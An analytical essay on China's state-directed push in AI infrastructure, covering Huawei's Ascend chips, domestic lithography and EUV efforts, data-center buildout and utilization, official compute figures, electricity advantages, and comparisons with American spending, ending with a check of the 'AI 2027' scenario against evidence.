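Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC is its main manufacturer. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Demand has still exceeded supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer 950DT chips at one data center, according to The Straits Times. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

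Huawei's Eric Xu claims that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). This is plausible, but it makes Huawei look more competitive than it is, because the American and Chinese governments have both been keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. Leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running the models.

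Not all of Huawei's Ascend chips are fully Chinese. In 2025 the research company TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C and found processor parts from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 950 series is the first to use memory that Huawei designed itself. This is progress on a serious bottleneck, but Huawei has disclosed little about how much of this memory it can get made.

Lithography has also advanced. In July 2026, the first five Chinese immersion DUV machines went to factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), reportedly with guidance from experts at State Council level. A month earlier, the forecasting group AI Futures Project had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That date now looks rather late, but five machines in testing are far from commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps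 examined* (James, 2026) puts the Chinese target at five machines a year, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML makes.

The EUV program comes closest to the old weapons program. In December 2025 Reuters described it as a secret effort that participants likened to the Manhattan Project. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, oversees it, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes. A team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

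The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts before its machines could process wafers fast enough for commercial use. Chinese engineers have thus shown that they can make the light, but a single prototype is little evidence that they can build a machine reliable enough for daily use in a factory.

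### The September 2026 plan

On September 15, 2026, the industry ministry and the state's main economic planning agency published a plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030. They put "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its basic industrial tasks. They want better processors and memory, more advanced manufacturing, and Chinese EDA software, and they promise to support clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips. In People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong names lithography, EDA and high-end materials as the main weak points.

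The program is broad, which makes more sense here than in the 2017 AI plan because making chips depends on every part of the supply chain. The numerical targets are less convincing. Electronics companies are to reach combined revenue of 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and spend 3.5% of revenue on research. Their revenue grew by 18.5% in the first half of 2026. At that rate they would pass 30 trillion yuan in under three years, and they could do so by selling more phones and screens. Either chip yield or the share of lithography machines made in China would be a better measure of whether the plan is working.

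### State direction or export controls?

The Chinese case for state direction is strongest in lithography. In Global Times' *China eyes mobilizing nationwide resources for breakthroughs in core tech* (2022), the analyst Fu Liang argues that small Chinese companies had neither the money nor the research ability to build a lithography machine, and could not bear the risk. A new machine also has to work with other suppliers' lenses, light sources and materials, and then perform well in a factory. Fu thinks only the government could bring these companies together. ASML's history partly supports him. The company relied on publicly funded research in Europe and the United States, but it also had demanding private customers who invested in its work.

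Critics reply that the money has produced little at the frontier. Defenders of the policy see waste as a consequence of backing many attempts. Duchâtel and colleagues report that many Chinese analysts regard excess capacity as "intentional inefficiency," in which rival local governments build overlapping factories, weak companies fail and the state consolidates the survivors. This is a reasonable defense of duplication when the attempts differ and officials let failing companies close, but it does not excuse Wuhan Hongxin, from which the industry learned very little about making chips. It also fits poorly with a slogan about concentrating resources, because it justifies spreading them across competing projects.

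Export controls deserve much of the credit for recent progress. Putting an untested Chinese machine on a production line is risky, and factory managers had little reason to do it while they could buy better foreign machines. AI companies had the same reason to prefer Nvidia's chips. The controls gave domestic suppliers the willing customers that state investment could not, and those customers brought revenue and the practical experience needed to improve.

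Controls only create demand, but someone has to be able to meet it. Russia has faced severe restrictions on chips since 2022 without building an advanced chip industry. China already had SMIC, plenty of engineers and a growing equipment industry. Sales of Chinese chipmaking equipment had been growing by more than 20% a year since the late 2000s, according to Caixin, and by more than 30% from 2017, well before the broad American controls. A state research program that began in 2008 had supported that growth.

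The most likely explanation is that state funding built much of the industry and export controls then pushed Chinese customers to use it. No one can measure the two effects separately. The controls also reduce output by denying Chinese factories the best machines.

Beijing's behavior suggests that it considers guaranteed customers essential. In November 2025 it told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, and ordered those less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. Its limits on H200 imports also protect Huawei and its Chinese competitors in the private market. The Big Fund's accounts don't show the harm this does to Chinese AI developers, who are short of compute while hundreds of thousands of chips made for them sit in Hong Kong.

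## Data centers, computing power and electricity

A chip is useful to an AI developer only once it is housed, powered and connected to other chips. The party-state should be better at this work than at chipmaking, because data centers need land and power lines, and Chinese governments have decades of practice in supplying both.

### East Data, West Computing

In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, launched a project to join the country's data centers into one computing network. "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) followed in February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), a study by the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes the aim as processing data from the developed east in western regions, which have cooler weather and plentiful renewable energy.

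The planners chose eight hubs, but only Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia are remote. Three surround Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the Pearl River Delta, and the last covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the biggest cities in the west. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* argues that most new capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Companies there are reluctant to send work hundreds of miles away because the distance causes delays and skilled technicians are scarce in the west.

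That criticism is less convincing for AI training, which can run for weeks without a user waiting for a reply. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. One of them is Huawei's site at Horinger, outside the Inner Mongolian capital. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's power capacity at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion.

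Companies now drive much of the construction. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. The state telecom companies, which held most of the market in the 2010s, still own a third of the Chinese capacity. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth and rents nearly all of it. The state telecom companies are still expanding, and China Mobile has signed contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, Xinhua reports.

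### What 2,185 EFLOPS measures

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the total was 177% higher than a year earlier and that the industry ministry wants it to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030.

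The figure is a theoretical peak that assumes all the installed AI chips run at full speed all the time. Officials announced it without giving a utilization rate, the share of that capacity that does useful work. The figure also makes no distinction between old and new chips, although an old chip with slow memory may be useless for training a large model.

Officials also did not state the numerical precision. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, peaks at about 2 quadrillion calculations per second at 8 bits and half that at 16. The Chinese total is therefore equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s if officials counted at 8 bits, or 2.2 million if they counted at 16.

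An outside estimate supports the second reading. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a total of about 2 million. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official figure for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS. That comes to 1.6 million H100s at 16 bits but only 800,000 at 8 bits. The official number therefore looks believable as a count of hardware, though the match is rough because Epoch's smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million and officials may not count smuggled chips.

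### Many weak chips against a few strong ones

A simple formula shows how much of that hardware's capacity a developer can use:

useful compute = chips × peak speed × utilization

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 much faster ones. The table uses the 16-bit speeds and power figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* and an assumed 30% utilization for both systems. One PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS.

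| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed per chip | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS |
| Peak speed of the system | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| Useful compute at 30% utilization | 90 PFLOPS | 54 PFLOPS |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per useful PFLOPS | 6.2 kW | 2.7 kW |

Huawei's system does two-thirds more useful work, but it needs more than five times as many chips and uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of computing.

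The result depends heavily on utilization. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei engineers report 30% utilization when training a large model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with 4,000. At 18.9% utilization, the CloudMatrix would deliver 57 useful PFLOPS, barely more than the Nvidia system at 30%, while using nearly four times the power.

Nvidia's customers don't always reach 30% either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for training on the newer B300 chip, but the model and setup were different, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips are easier to use. Huawei also relied on its own engineers, who know the chips best, to reach 30%. Even with their help, DeepSeek had to go back to Nvidia chips.

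Huawei is now linking many more chips into a single system. *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) describes systems of thousands of linked domestic chips as the main theme of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Huawei's next system is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips, with shipments due at the end of 2026.

Peak speed grows in proportion to the number of chips, but useful compute may not. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can reach every other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so data traveling between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. The design works well if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the software does this.

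### Idle data centers

Local governments began rushing to build AI computing centers in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI fashionable. According to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, the central government had endorsed building moderately ahead of demand and encouraged local officials with subsidies. By late 2024, nearly 150 AI computing centers were operating and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction, ChinaTalk reports, citing the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*.

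Many of the new centers stood partly empty. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure is hard to check, and "unused" can mean several things. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), the telecom executive Zheng Zheng distinguishes between chips that operators have installed, chips that customers have rented, and chips that are doing productive work.

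*Science and Technology Daily* described one western center that had filled fewer than half of its racks and ran its installed servers at under 30% utilization. Together, these figures mean that the center was using less than 15% of its planned capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

Local officials often built these centers as they had built property, expecting tenants to arrive later but with little idea who they would be. Many projects were planned for a large number of Chinese companies training their own large models, but most of those companies gave up training once they could download good models. Demand moved toward inference (running finished models for users), which works better on smaller groups of chips near the customers.

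Meanwhile, leading developers were short of compute. In July 2026, Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, still found a shortage of advanced capacity alongside idle lower-end capacity, and blamed the idle capacity on incompatible software and poor coordination. The buildings and their grid connections will be useful for decades, so Beijing's defenders can fairly compare them to railways and power lines, which also looked excessive when they were new. The comparison doesn't hold for AI chips, which lose much of their value within a few years.

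### One national network

Beijing's remedy is to connect the centers so that customers anywhere can use their spare capacity. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, predicted that computing would become like electricity, which people buy without caring where it comes from. His laboratory and Huawei led an early version of such a network, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. Zhang Yunquan, another computer scientist, complained in 2024 that too many competing models had scattered the country's computing resources. He wanted more direct control and called on the state to form teams like those of "two bombs, one satellite."

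The government's approach has been closer to Gao's. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, by 2025 it was screening new projects for minimum utilization and signed purchase contracts, and planning a platform with the three state telecom companies to sell unused capacity. By September 2026 it had approved 17 regional connection points, and operators had built more than 70 high-speed links between the hubs and major regions. The industry ministry said it could now monitor computing capacity nationwide. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research institute under the ministry, said policy had shifted from building facilities to getting companies to use them.

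Computing power is harder to pool than electricity. Kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, but a program written for Nvidia chips may not run on Huawei's. A network can usefully send separate small jobs to idle machines, but it cannot easily combine scattered chips to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and long distances slow them down.

The 2030 target also works against the new policy, because officials can reach 9,800 EFLOPS by installing chips that nobody uses. A target for the productive work chips do would be harder to measure, but it would give local governments less reason to repeat the mistakes of 2023 and 2024.

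### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest advantage in AI. Official figures show that China added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. That was roughly ten times as much as the United States added. Everlyn and colleagues report that the state grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

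AI still uses a small share of China's electricity. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) reports that computing centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, less than 2% of the national total. The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion by 2030, or about 6%. The Carnegie commentary finds that planners now treat data centers as a way to use surplus wind and solar power in the west, and want some of them to connect directly to clean power plants. In parts of China, wholesale electricity prices already fall below zero on sunny and windy afternoons.

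Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025. This brought the price down to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 9.1 cents for American industry. At those prices, Huawei's system in the table would still cost about 40% more to power, per unit of computing, than Nvidia's in the United States.

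The power grid is better in some areas than in others. A Chinese operator can often finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year, but Wang Zesen, a researcher at the grid company serving northern Hebei, told a recent conference that connecting one to a high-voltage substation takes at least three to five years. Data centers already use more than 10% of the electricity in his area. Operators there have started to reduce their demand at peak times. One evening in August, 11 centers freed up more than 100 megawatts within about 10 minutes.

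American developers also have to win over local residents. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, Political Wire reported, citing CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Chinese residents have no such vote, and Everlyn and colleagues note that public protests have rarely delayed construction. This helps China build faster, but it also means that local officials faced one fewer check when they built unneeded centers.

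### Where cheap power stops helping

Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it doesn't give the country more chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) made this point when Huawei's system appeared, stating that China was short of chips, not power.

Huawei makes too few AI chips to use much of China's power advantage. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce AI chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If these chips need as much power as those at Horinger, the year's production will draw about 1.8 gigawatts, excluding cooling. This is less than 1% of the generating capacity that China added in 2025, although solar panels and wind turbines run at full output only part of the time.

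Lower electricity prices would not save AI data centers much money. The NDRC justified moving data centers west partly by saying that electricity can account for 70% of their operating costs, but operating costs exclude the chips and the building. ChinaTalk puts electricity at about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI center over three years, so halving the price would save about 2.5%. The discounts probably matter more as an incentive to buy domestic chips.

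Electricity supply could become decisive later. In a LessWrong discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one commenter gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography while American developers run short of electricity. That is plausible, but EUV lithography is the hardest problem in chipmaking.

### Who concentrates more?

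The slogan's boldest claim is that socialist countries concentrate resources better than capitalist ones. In AI infrastructure, the spending figures point the other way.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than double what they spent a year earlier. According to *Who Owns the Future?*, a data website by Visuals for Humans, the five largest American cloud companies expected to spend $645 billion in 2026, an average of about $161 billion a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance because it is privately held. But even if ByteDance spent as much as the other three combined, the American quarterly average would be about four times the Chinese total.

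Government money narrows the spending gap between China and the five American companies but does not close it. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year, including about $56 billion from governments. The five American companies spent $443 billion in 2025. China's new plan for the communications industry calls for 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030, which is less than those companies expected to spend in 2026 alone. Dollar comparisons overstate the difference because construction is cheaper in China, but American spending is still larger after accounting for this.

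China has been much better at building data centers than at filling them with advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. China therefore has only about 14% as much AI compute as the United States, although it has more than 40% as much data center capacity, measured by power.

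Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, so a chip's location does not always show who controls it. Ownership is even more concentrated on the American side than location is. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

The American companies could concentrate resources on this scale without a national plan because they had large profits, willing investors and access to Nvidia's chips. The party-state may still persist longer if investors lose confidence. But Chinese AI also depends on private money, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all spent more cash than they brought in that quarter.

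*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion when it compares China with the "G7+", its term for a group of advanced economies. It puts China ahead in energy, the G7+ far ahead in chips and cloud infrastructure, and the two level in AI models. Forecasts of China's future share vary. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will own about 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, up from about 11%. That growth would probably require a steady supply of foreign chips, or domestic memory production that expands much faster than Epoch AI expects.

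### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains the best-known picture of China fully concentrating its AI resources. It is a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, Xi commits to a national AI push in mid-2026 and begins to nationalize the country's AI research. The leading researchers join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and the government builds a giant data center zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant on the east coast. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

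The scenario put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12%, which was roughly accurate. But there is no public evidence that China has pooled that compute as the scenario described. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others still run separate laboratories and compete for chips. Officials counted 42 large AI computing clusters at the end of 2025, and Beijing intends its network to link scattered centers rather than replace them with one.

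Horinger is one of the largest known Chinese sites, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is around 4% of the national total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and 7% of the computing power at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A secret site is possible, but one holding half of China's AI chips would be hard to hide from satellites, and the companies that lost those chips would have trouble running their services.
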